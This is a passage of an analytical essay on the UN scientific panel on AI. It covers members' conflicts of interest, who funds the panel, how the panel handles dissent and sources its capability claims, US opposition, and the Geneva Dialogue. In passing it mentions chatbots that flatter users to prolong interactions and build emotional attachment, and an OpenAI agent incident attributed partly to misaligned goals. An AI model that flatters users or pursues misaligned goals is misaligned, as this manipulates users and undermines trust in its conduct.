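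Company employees may not feel free to use what they know. Oweke notes that some of the four members' employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. The members' promise not to take instructions covers employers too, but company staff, like state employees, may know what their employer wants without being told. Technology firms also often pay senior staff partly in shares.

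Four people cannot control a panel of 40, but they could have more influence in a small working group, where the company employee may also know the most about the subject. The members share credit for the preliminary report, so readers cannot easily tell whether someone helped draft a passage about their own employer.

### The EU's question and Ressa's answer

At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest "in practice", given that many members had ties to major technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. According to UN Transcripts, it also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. Pakistan asked for safeguards too, because large companies play a big part in AI research and infrastructure. France urged the members to stay detached from "considerations of power and money".

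Ressa replied that interest is different from interference. Governments, companies and civil society all have a lot at stake in AI and watch the Panel closely, which she called healthy. Against interference, she said, the members had these safeguards:

- disclosure of conflicts of interest, repeated over time
- confidentiality arrangements
- clear and limited roles for the people who support the members
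- strict limits on who can enter meetings and see documents

She added that members bring up any concern about undue influence and are "very transparent about it among the panel".

Most of these measures keep outsiders away from the panel. They address the EU's point about affiliated organisations, but they do not restrict a member who works for Google. The main safeguard on the list for members themselves is disclosure, and Ressa did not explain what happens after someone discloses a conflict. Because the transparency is "among the panel", everyone else also has to trust the outcome.

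Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, gives a fuller account of the selection stage. According to Kahl, it included assessing candidates' declarations before nomination and agreeing on safeguards where necessary. One safeguard was recusal, meaning a member stays out of work in which they have an interest. Kahl presents this as an example of handling conflicts well. It is better than disclosure alone, but the public does not know how many members have such agreements or which subjects they cover.

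The wording of resolution 79/325 may help explain why. The UN General Assembly required candidates, and then members for as long as they serve, to make "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ones. It did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, although the same resolution asked for donations to the Panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

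Since June the Panel does not seem to have published either the declarations or its own rules on conflicts of interest. On 21 September its members' page still had only short biographies. In its FAQ, the United Nations cites the disclosure requirement to explain how members will stay impartial, but does not mention publication. According to the United Nations, Guterres told the members in March that "conflict-of-interest safeguards" would help make their advice trusted. Governments and the public will find it harder to trust that advice when they cannot see how the safeguards work.

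The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a post from Sberbank's technology arm about a new version of its language model, GigaChat. The post appears among references for models from China, France, India, Japan and South Korea, so the members were probably just surveying what was available. But Neznamov works for Sberbank, and without published rules, readers cannot know whether a member in that position may suggest such a source or must leave it to colleagues.

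### Grants and other roles

The biographies give members' jobs but say little about who funds their research. Marivate's university chair is named after Absa, a South African bank, and that tie is visible only in the chair's title. Other members may have sponsors that the biographies don't name.

Kahl looks closely at Bengio, who has an unusual number of public roles. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, without holding a competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's relationship with Bengio, then chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Mila could hire the staff who would research and draft the report under Bengio's direction.

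LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, then won a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months from the Alignment Project, a programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio leads the funded project and sits on the programme's expert advisory board. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing grants. It did not answer the part of the question about declared interests and recusal.

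The grant covers LawZero's staff and overheads and is not a payment to Bengio, and Kahl does not allege wrongdoing. Kahl argues that each institution can check its own decision properly without anyone checking how an expert's roles affect one another. Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. Kahl wants each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they bear on its own work, but does not want a global supervisor for such appointments.

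The independence of UN Panel members depends on who funds their research as well as who employs them. The Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026, so a Panel member with no company job can use one of its grants to lead research that companies may have helped to pay for.

Such funding does not always give a member a reason to go easy on companies. An AI safety organisation, for example, may attract more money if governments worry more about losing control of AI. That does not make Bengio's warnings wrong, and specialists in child safety or African languages would also benefit from more attention to their subjects. But these incentives are a good reason for declarations to cover grants from governments and charities as well as from companies.

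The EU's question about affiliated organisations is also relevant to Bengio's institute, Mila, which announced in July that several members of its community had contributed to the preliminary report. They may have been Panel members with a connection to Mila, or assistants who helped Bengio with research. The report lists only UN personnel as support staff. Naming any outside helpers in the 2027 report would be easy and would answer part of the EU's question.

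### Who pays for the Panel

The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which meant no new money from the UN budget. It encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute, including by paying travel costs for people from developing countries. The resolution does not prohibit donations from AI companies.

None of the donors named so far is an AI company. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group started by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

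In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues argued that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence. The preliminary report gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. They thought these gaps showed why the Panel needed itemised disclosure, though they did not allege capture. They also found it awkward that the members warn of a few rich countries and firms dominating AI while three high-income governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth" pay for their work.

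The amounts show how much the Panel depends on each donor. A government that pays for nearly everything could end the in-person meetings by not renewing its contribution, while losing one of four equal donors would do much less harm. Spain's €3 million contribution is public, but it was for the UN's AI governance work in general, so it does not show how much went to the Panel.

The conditions attached to a donation probably matter even more. Donors partly set the agenda when they pay for a thematic brief on a subject they chose, but not when they pay for a retreat where members can discuss whatever they like.

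Donors can have ties to members as well. Yutaka Matsuo, the Panel's Japanese member, chairs the expert committee on AI strategy in Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is a donor. Both facts are public, but a reader has to find them in separate documents. Neither is evidence that Japan's money affected the report.

Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, or at least to give money that is earmarked for the Panel but not tied to one project. No government could then claim to have paid for a particular brief. Pooling might bring in less money, though, because donors often like to pay for something they can show to voters or trustees. The pool would also need enough donors, and the Panel has few.

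A common funding pool might at least keep the scientists out of fundraising. The Secretariat has two people for fundraising and logistics, but in June Bengio himself asked delegates to keep paying for retreats. Members also plan to study how well governments' AI rules work, and it would be better if they did not have to ask those governments for money.

The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the Umeå lab has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures give no amounts either, though an opinion article needs less scrutiny than a UN assessment. Tech Policy Press also published this criticism even though the Omidyar Network Fund supports the body being criticized.

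### How other scientific bodies disclose interests

Declarations of interest are normal in international scientific committees, but organisations differ in who gets to see them. Tucker and colleagues compare three approaches:

- The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes individual members' disclosure forms in searchable databases.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
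- At the IPCC, experts disclose their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them.

The Panel's approach seems closest to the IPCC's, judging from Ressa's and Kahl's accounts, although the Panel has not announced a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues prefer the medicines agency's approach because the Panel itself warns about concentrated power. They also want a permanent conflict-of-interest committee, rules on recusal and balanced teams of authors.

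Publishing the forms would let a journalist or a diplomat compare a member's interests with a chapter in a few minutes. With confidential review, outsiders have to trust that the committee asked the right questions. But some experts might refuse to serve if they had to publish details of their finances, especially in countries where that could expose them to harassment. The UN could reduce this problem by publishing only the source of each interest and a rough range for its value.

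Recusal is harder to apply to the Panel than to a medicines regulator. An expert who owns shares in a drug company can sit out the decision on that company's drug. But Google and Microsoft are involved in so much of AI that strict recusal would leave Barral and Tadesse with little to do. Recusal makes more sense for a narrow document like the September brief, which concerned one company. For the annual report, balanced teams are more practical. A company employee could contribute to a chapter as long as most of the other authors had no such ties and readers knew who all the authors were.

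Tucker and colleagues address these proposals to governments and the UN Secretariat because they think the Panel cannot set up the whole system alone. But Panel members could agree to publish their own declarations now, and nothing in the resolution forbids it.

### The *Byline Times* investigation

On 25 September, four days after the Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, Ahmed reported in the British outlet *Byline Times* that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". According to the headline, those companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other outlet seems to have independently confirmed the findings by early December.

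The report makes a serious claim about ties, but showing influence requires different evidence. Payment records could show that a donor had financed OpenAI and also supported the Panel or an institute where a member works. Showing that the donor had influenced the findings would require evidence such as a passage that members removed after a donor complained, or a subject they avoided at a donor's request.

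The UN's acknowledgement does not prove influence either, because a conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be partial whether or not they act on it. The General Assembly expected some candidates to have conflicts, so it required them to declare their interests. If the selection process included recusal agreements where necessary, as Kahl writes, the UN may have been acknowledging conflicts it already knew about and had dealt with. It may also have missed something important. Published declarations would help readers judge which is more likely.

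The brief gives little support to the idea that OpenAI's backers bought leniency. The members faulted basic cybersecurity, and Bengio said in the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". OpenAI's investors are unlikely to have asked for such criticism.

Instead of leniency, however, a donor might want more attention to the dangers of AI in general and less to one company's negligence. If the brief blamed the model for the company's failures, as the Umeå researchers later complained, that would fit such a motive. It would fit an innocent explanation equally well, because researchers had warned about misaligned goals long before the Panel existed.

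In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the preliminary report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. This could suit companies that want to avoid blame for what their products do. But Salvaggio traces the shift toward this omission through major policy definitions since 2019, so it began years before anyone donated to the Panel. The Panel's members also attributed harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", which Salvaggio calls sensible, and warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms could undermine democratic accountability.

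## How the panel weighs evidence and handles disagreement

In Madrid the members discussed what would happen if one of them objected to a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. This was a practical worry because the report had 40 authors and a fixed publication date. Their solution prevents one member from blocking the others, but governments have so far learned nothing from it about where the members disagree.

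### The right to dissent

Bengio told the General Assembly in June that each member gets time at the end of the writing period to read the whole text and give a "go/no-go", according to UN Transcripts. A member who disagrees can have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but cannot veto the majority's view. Nobody used the option to state a disagreement in the preliminary report. Bengio said the members had managed to negotiate instead, and that they would keep "that door open".

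Ressa told the same meeting that any member could register that they could not support a wording, and "that dissent stays visible". The published report shows no dissent, though it may have been visible to other members. Bengio also said that, in seeking consensus, the panel sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. He did not say whether that meant, for example, 21 members or 35.

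At the July launch, co-chair Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations. That is not quite consistent with the report's disclaimer, in which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Some findings may therefore have had the support of most members but not all, and readers cannot tell which.

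Ressa called the text "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She meant that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so only the cautious version survived. That is plausible for warnings, but the members also argued over AI's opportunities, and the same process could have removed hopeful claims. A minister could learn from her remark that the scientists are more worried than their report suggests, but not what worries them or how many of them share the concern.

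Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements, even though its mandate is to document them. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions, and set out competing scientific views with the basis for each. They are right that the report doesn't show what the 40 members disagreed about.

The members are less fair about disagreement among other researchers, though the report covers it in places. For example, they write that some experts link recent election cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. A footnote on the US economy also explains where forecasters disagree. Most of the disagreement in one large survey of forecasts was between people who considered the same scenario for AI progress but differed over how labour markets would absorb it. This is useful to a government because it means that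 better predictions of AI's capabilities would not settle the argument.

A panel needs rules for handling disagreement among its own members and in the wider field, since its members can agree unanimously that the field is divided. The *International AI Safety Report* has rules for both. According to one UK government page, it must acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. According to another, it can note dissenting views when its own authors still disagree. In June the United Kingdom asked whether the UN Panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs responded to other parts of the British statement but did not answer that question.

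### What confidence levels would add

Tucker and colleagues also want "calibrated confidence and uncertainty language", meaning a fixed scale of terms, each used the same way throughout. In the best-known version, IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

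The Panel's finding on young workers shows what such a scale would change. In one chapter, the members write that employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero. They call this contrast evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. Near the end of the report, however, they write that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of AI's effects on the labour market. A trade union could accurately quote the first passage, and an employers' group the last.

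With a confidence scale, the members would have to separate three claims and rate each one. The ratings here are only illustrative:

- Young Americans in exposed occupations lost ground: medium confidence, because the report cites one study for it, by a team at Stanford.
- AI caused the loss: low to medium, because something else, such as a general slump in technology hiring, could have hit the same occupations at the same time.
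- Institutions explain why Denmark was different: low, because two studies in two countries can differ in many other ways. The US figure covers one age group, and the report gives no age range for the Danish one.

A fixed scale would also stop the report from stating a claim with more certainty the second time it appears. On page 12, one in four chatbot conversations "reportedly" relate to health or wellness, but page 31 repeats the claim without "reportedly".

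The September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar problem. The members called overlooked cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the OpenAI incident, so readers could see which explanation they put first. But the release also includes the flat statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no indication of whether this is a firm finding or a warning about where things may be heading.

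The members have little time to agree on ratings, but using them could make consensus easier. A member who would refuse to state an alarming claim as fact might accept it with a low confidence rating, and governments would see some of the concerns that the members left out to reach agreement.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

Confidence ratings are most useful when evidence is limited, and evidence about AI will probably stay limited for some time. Bengio told the Assembly that researchers need months or years to carry out and publish a study, while companies deploy the technology at scale without waiting. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, the members call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can either act now without enough scientific support or wait for the evidence and perhaps act too late.

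Bengio said governments can err by guarding against a risk that never materialises or by ignoring a real one for lack of evidence. He suggested letting the stakes guide the decision, as risk managers do. At the launch he applied the same reasoning to the future of AI. Some researchers think progress has plateaued, although he saw no evidence of that, and some people in companies think AI could be designing its own successors in 18 months to two years. He called himself agnostic and said decisions should hold up whichever scenario comes true.

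This is sensible, but high stakes alone do not determine what a government should do. A government could cite the possible harms to justify restricting AI companions for children, and a company could oppose the restriction by citing the benefits to lonely teenagers. To decide, the government also needs some idea of how likely each outcome is. Even a rough, low-confidence range of probabilities would help more than a list of plausible scenarios.

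Waiting for more evidence can also be worthwhile, as one of the report's own case studies suggests. In a randomised experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. An education ministry acting on these scores would have judged the ordinary chatbot a success, but students who had relied on it underperformed in later tests, which suggested that they had learned less.

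On its web page for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes Guterres as saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that this clashes with the report, in which the members call governing under uncertainty "normal". The blogger notes that parliaments regulated steam boilers, food and ships by demanding access for inspectors and punishing false claims, long before anyone could fully explain the physics and chemistry.

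The boiler example is useful because inspection also produces evidence. A government that requires access to AI systems does not have to rely on a particular forecast, and it will know more the following year. Ressa similarly said at the launch that official statisticians and independent evaluators could measure AI's economic effects if they had privacy-preserving access to data. Bengio added that most of the money in AI is in private hands, and that the report points to a need for more research outside the leading companies.

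### Where the capability claims come from

The panel's members warn in the report that, without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues accuse the members of relying on developers' evidence for their own claims about capabilities without explaining how they correct for it.

One of their examples is weak. They mention METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. METR, the evaluator that also investigated the OpenAI incident, times human experts on software tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI can finish. It depends on developers for models to test but does not build them, so its figures are not a company's claims about its own product.

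For the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, the members cite a leaderboard run by Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so does business with firms it ranks. But they took the scores for FrontierMath, another benchmark, from Epoch AI, a research group. The members do not make the correction that Tucker and colleagues wanted to see, which is to say how far their own warning about memorised answers applies to the scores they print.

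The charge is strongest for a two-page cybersecurity box on AI models that find flaws in software, above all Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had released only to selected organisations. According to flyingpenguin, the box relies on three self-interested sources: a technical report by Anthropic, the company's announcement of the programme that gave those organisations access, and a blog post from Mozilla, which took part in the programme.

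The blogger is slightly wrong about the references, and the actual sourcing reflects worse on the Panel. The members cite Anthropic's technical report elsewhere, but not in the box. The box gives no citation for several of its most striking claims, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that processes video. It also gives none for a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents replicate known vulnerabilities. The members call CyberGym an academic benchmark, but readers cannot tell who ran it on the new models.

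The Firefox claim has better support. The members report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. They cite Mozilla's own engineers, who know what they fixed and had little reason to exaggerate the number of holes in their product. The engineers took part in Anthropic's programme, so they were not impartial, and extra staff effort may account for some of the increase. Still, the evidence comes from a customer rather than from Anthropic itself. The members also understate the increase, calling it a "1,000% surge" when their own figures give more than 1,300%.

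Mozilla's post, which dates from May, also disproves the blogger's claim that the Panel's record was "frozen at 7 April" and included nothing after Anthropic's launch publicity.

The OpenBSD flaw is the most disputed example. The blogger calls the Panel's account of it "disproven" because the security company AISLE reproduced Anthropic's showcase bugs in April using eight models that anyone can download. But reproducing a flaw confirms that it exists. AISLE's result is instead evidence against the idea that only the most advanced models can find such flaws. How strong that evidence is depends on how much help the smaller models had, since it is easier to spot a bug in code that someone has already picked out than in a whole operating system.

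The members should still have mentioned AISLE's result, which was public more than two months before their report, because the Panel exists to document this kind of scientific disagreement. They say that developers have restricted access to these models because of the danger. If freely available models can do much of the same work, the restrictions protect people less than the box implies, and governments have less time to prepare.

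The blogger also objected that officials who could read only the translated executive summary got the vendor's claims without the evidence behind them. But the summary does not mention Mythos or any of these bugs, so those officials did not see the claims the blogger distrusts most. They did miss the list of evidence gaps and the disclaimer, which is a fair complaint.

The blogger proposes that the next UN report exclude any capability claim supported only by the vendor's word. This would keep out weak evidence, but also most information about unreleased models, including some that governments urgently need. It would be enough to attribute each claim in the text and note whether anyone outside the company has checked it. The panel's members already do some of this. A footnote on chatbot use begins "OpenAI reports" and adds that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. In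 the cybersecurity box, however, they write that a model "uncovered" the flaw without attributing the claim.

### The missing developers

Salvaggio objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people behind the technology, which is a more basic objection than any disagreement over sources. The Panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", and then describes how these systems infer outputs from inputs.

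Earlier definitions of AI gave people a larger role. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with varying autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union restored "designed" in its 2024 AI Act. The Panel left out both design and objectives, so its definition doesn't indicate that anyone decided what the system was for, which Salvaggio calls the "system from nowhere".

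The members show the same habit elsewhere in the report, where they write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". This sentence gives the chatbots a motive and doesn't mention the companies. According to Salvaggio, training on people's ratings strengthened the tendency, and executives released the product anyway because their business depends on keeping users engaged.

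That sentence is better for a regulator because it identifies decisions a company could have made differently. But Salvaggio goes too far in calling the people responsible for these harms "effectively absent from the report". On the same page as the sycophancy passage, the members write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and list the choices that shape it. They also write that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". At the launch, Bengio said the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under society's rules and incentives.

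Salvaggio is right that the report has almost nothing on the workers who label data and moderate content. The members mention labelled data mainly as a "bottleneck" for developers, although they include data annotation in the supply chain they want to investigate further.

Salvaggio's larger fear is that governments will copy the definition and lose sight of who is accountable. The AI Act suggests that this need not happen. Its definition also doesn't say that humans set the objectives, yet providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. Lawmakers can assign responsibility in a separate article from the definition. The risk is greater for a country with no AI law and few specialists, where officials may rely entirely on the Panel to understand the subject. The members could add a sentence in 2027 saying that people design these systems and set objectives for them.

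### Does spreading AI entrench the companies that own it?

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN wants a few companies to have less power but also wants every country to adopt AI quickly, which means buying more from those companies. Even a data centre built by a local firm may depend on NVIDIA chips, OpenAI models, and Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services, so a country can gain computing capacity without gaining much control.

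McNeil warns that a Global AI Fund could deepen this dependence if technology firms pay into it or supply computing power and models. McNeil calls the fund "the Panel's proposed response", but the Panel did not propose it. The Panel's report mentions it in only one sentence, which states that financing from many sources, "including the Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General, may help". This mildly endorses the fund without recommending it. The members offer no evidence that it would help and do not discuss who would control the money.

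Other passages support McNeil better. The members suggest that preferential access to companies' models and computing credits may help local developers, although both would tie those developers more closely to the suppliers. They also write that wider access to computing power and investment in regional development would reduce dependency "while opening new markets for suppliers", but McNeil sees those new markets as part of the problem.

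The members warn that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose "practical control" over standards and safeguards. They also point out that a downloadable model lets a country keep sensitive data at home, and that its producer cannot later revoke access but also cannot step in if someone misuses the model. They do not compare these options to show which would reduce dependence most, though they could do so without telling governments which one to choose.

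McNeil also criticises the Panel for failing to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over computing power, data and talent, though its mandate forbids such recommendations. Bengio defends that rule, saying that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. McNeil counters that preferences come in earlier, when people decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk.

The members do not always separate the two themselves. In the passage on chatbots and young users, they write that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is advice to legislators, even if general. McNeil could reasonably ask why the members were willing to give such advice on product safety but not on the concentration of power.

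The November brief on capacity-building partly addresses the concern about dependence. According to the UN Innovation Network (UNIN), the members found that AI applications designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. A health ministry that needs a tool for reading eye scans may not need a frontier model, so it can avoid some of the dependence that McNeil describes, though it may still have to rent servers from one of the same few companies.

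## Whether governments will use the findings

The Panel can tell a health ministry that a small tool for reading eye scans works, but the ministry decides whether to buy it. Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* quotes Ressa on this problem just before the Geneva Dialogue: "Now the question is, will its Member States move?"

In April, Fair Observer warned that the Panel might produce reports that are "cited widely but acted upon narrowly". In the same article, it expressed concern that UN advisory bodies gain too much influence by shaping expectations. Both could be true in different countries, since a government with no AI specialists may follow the Panel closely while the US government ignores it.

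### From a finding to a policy

Suppose the Panel finds that companies' safety tests miss a dangerous ability. That finding could get lost at any of these steps:

1. The Panel publishes it. The members may have softened the wording to reach agreement, or left it too general for an official to use.
2. The Panel's co-chairs present it at the Global Dialogue. Delegates have two days for the whole of AI governance and may not discuss it.
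3. The Dialogue's own co-chairs, two ambassadors, summarise the discussion. They have to keep every government on board, so they may record only that opinions differed.
4. In 2027, the next pair of ambassadors consults governments on "common understandings". A government that dislikes the finding can resist it or offer a vaguer sentence.
5. Governments review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. They may welcome the common understandings and commit to nothing.
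6. National governments pass laws, set budgets and buy AI systems. They may lack the money, the staff or the will to act on the finding.

The last step does not depend on the four before it. A regulator who found the preliminary report convincing on 1 July could have started using it the next day, without waiting for an agreed text. This shorter route is probably more important, because only governments and legislatures can make rules that bind companies.

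In September 2025, Chatham House called the Panel and the Dialogue "mostly powerless" and named three obstacles: too little money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement. Lack of money has mainly limited the Panel's work, while the other two affect what governments do with it. Chatham House's realistic hope was for new norms, which would not be binding but could still be powerful. For example, if most governments came to expect companies to test chatbots for child safety before release, a company that skipped the tests might lose public contracts or find it harder to defend itself in court.

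### Why the United States voted no

The United States has been the Panel's strongest opponent, yet it let the General Assembly create the Panel by consensus in August 2025. Less than six months later, the US delegation demanded a vote on the appointment of the 40 members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

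The two events can be reconciled, because a government can join a consensus without liking the text. According to the United Nations, at the same meeting in August the United States forced a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The United States was therefore willing to be the only opponent that day, but chose not to be over AI.

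The United States was still unconvinced in August. A month earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had said that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or gave Chinese companies influence over standards for surveillance. It is unclear why the United States did not oppose the panel. It may have thought that a panel with no members or powers was not worth a fight.

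In February the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". According to the United Nations, Lovelace also called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection that would apply to almost any UN panel on AI, even one constituted differently. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, quotes another line from the speech: "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate." Lovelace wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

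The fullest explanation came later that month at the AI summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, argued that:

- governance has to serve the needs of particular people, so it must be local
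- a focus on safety and speculative risks protects companies that are already dominant and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy
- governments can use safety as an excuse for central control, which makes tyranny more likely
- forums such as the Global Dialogue "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", which could leave AI as underused as nuclear power was for decades

Kratsios offered other countries American technology instead, with new programmes to finance it and volunteers to help install it. Each country would own its systems and keep its data at home.

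These arguments apply poorly to the Panel, which has no power to regulate. Its members also share some of Kratsios's concerns, warning about dominant companies and describing what AI can do for poorer countries. The US offer is partly commercial. A government that buys a complete system from American suppliers might well want an independent account of how much control it would really have, and the Panel is one of the few bodies that could provide one.

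The objection applies more strongly to the wider process. The Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to produce common understandings on international governance, and Guterres has used the Panel's findings to argue for shared rules. A government that does not want such rules has a reason to resist them before other countries treat them as settled.

In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, answered the charge of overreach. Baerbock said anyone who questioned the UN's mandate would find the answer in the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That commitment is broad enough to cover a scientific report on AI, but it does not settle whether the UN should spend its limited money and attention on one, which was the other half of the US complaint.

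The US position also leaves some room for cooperation. In early June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The Panel's preliminary report covers two of those subjects, cybersecurity and deepfakes, and American officials could use that evidence without endorsing the Panel.

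### What the Panel can do without Washington

US opposition has not stopped the Panel from publishing. Its members rely mostly on published research, much of it American, and seven of them have their main jobs in the United States. The February vote showed that the United States cannot block a measure in the Assembly that most voting members support. The federal government also cannot easily keep a state legislature, a court or a university from using a public report.

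The losses from a US absence are harder to make up elsewhere. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites Panel figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Without the United States, an agreement on how to test the most advanced systems would therefore miss most of the companies that build them. The US government could also press those companies to give outside scientists better data, which the Panel has no power to do.

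US policy may also have an indirect effect. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that it often shapes how smaller or closely allied countries behave. A government that hopes for American chips or finance might support the Panel in a speech but avoid rules that American companies dislike. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the government could give another reason for avoiding the rules.

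### Whether the Panel should recommend policies

The Panel's supporters do not agree on what they want from it. At the June briefing, the G77 asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China wanted practical and effective recommendations, and the Philippines asked for ones aimed at developing countries. Brazil and Kenya spoke as if recommendations were already coming.

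India had aligned itself with the G77's statement, but its own statement favoured a narrower role for the Panel. Ambassador Harish Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, wanted the work to stay "firmly anchored in the mandate" that governments had agreed. According to UN Transcripts, India told the co-chairs that the Panel should not become a forum for "political negotiation or policy prescription". Switzerland also thought the Panel should not draft political recommendations. Egypt wanted governments to keep the central role in decisions.

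The European Union and the United Kingdom accepted the rule but asked how the Panel would tell governments that a finding clearly called for action without overstepping its mandate. Russia wanted a politically neutral report, then asked the members what steps governments should take to keep AI under human oversight, a question that is hard to answer without making recommendations.

Some countries want recommendations partly because they have too few specialists to interpret the findings. Uganda said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Algeria asked where countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts. A rich country can have a ministry's specialists work out how to respond to the report, but a country with only a few may find a short list of recommendations more useful.

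Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations. If it did, he said, it would soon become politicised and find it hard to stick to the evidence. Choices that depend on a country's values belong in the Dialogue. Ressa said of policy, "Actually, that's your job", but a few sentences later told delegates, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This was probably a slip in an unscripted answer, but it would not have clarified the rule for delegates who were already unsure about it.

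Bengio's reason is good. Two governments can accept the same estimate of job losses and still disagree about who should pay for retraining. If the Panel said who should pay, a government that disagreed would have a motive to attack the estimate.

But the members can avoid recommendations without being vague. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping global warming to about 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by around 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. It did not tell governments to adopt that target, but those that had could see how much they had to do. The Panel could answer Algeria in the same way, by comparing what countries with similar budgets gained from spending on training, local-language data or computing power. It could also answer the European Union by stating what is likely to happen if governments change nothing.

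The members list the effectiveness of tools for governing AI among the areas with too little research, so their first comparisons would be rough. Even a rough comparison would help a small ministry more than a general statement that capacity matters.

### What came out of Geneva

The first Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Each of them found the Panel's report on their chair. Guterres opened the meeting with three warnings drawn from it, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power, and the loss of shared truth. He then set out his own priorities, including common safety baselines for the most advanced systems, a child safety pledge for companies, and a global fund to help developing countries build skills and buy computing power.

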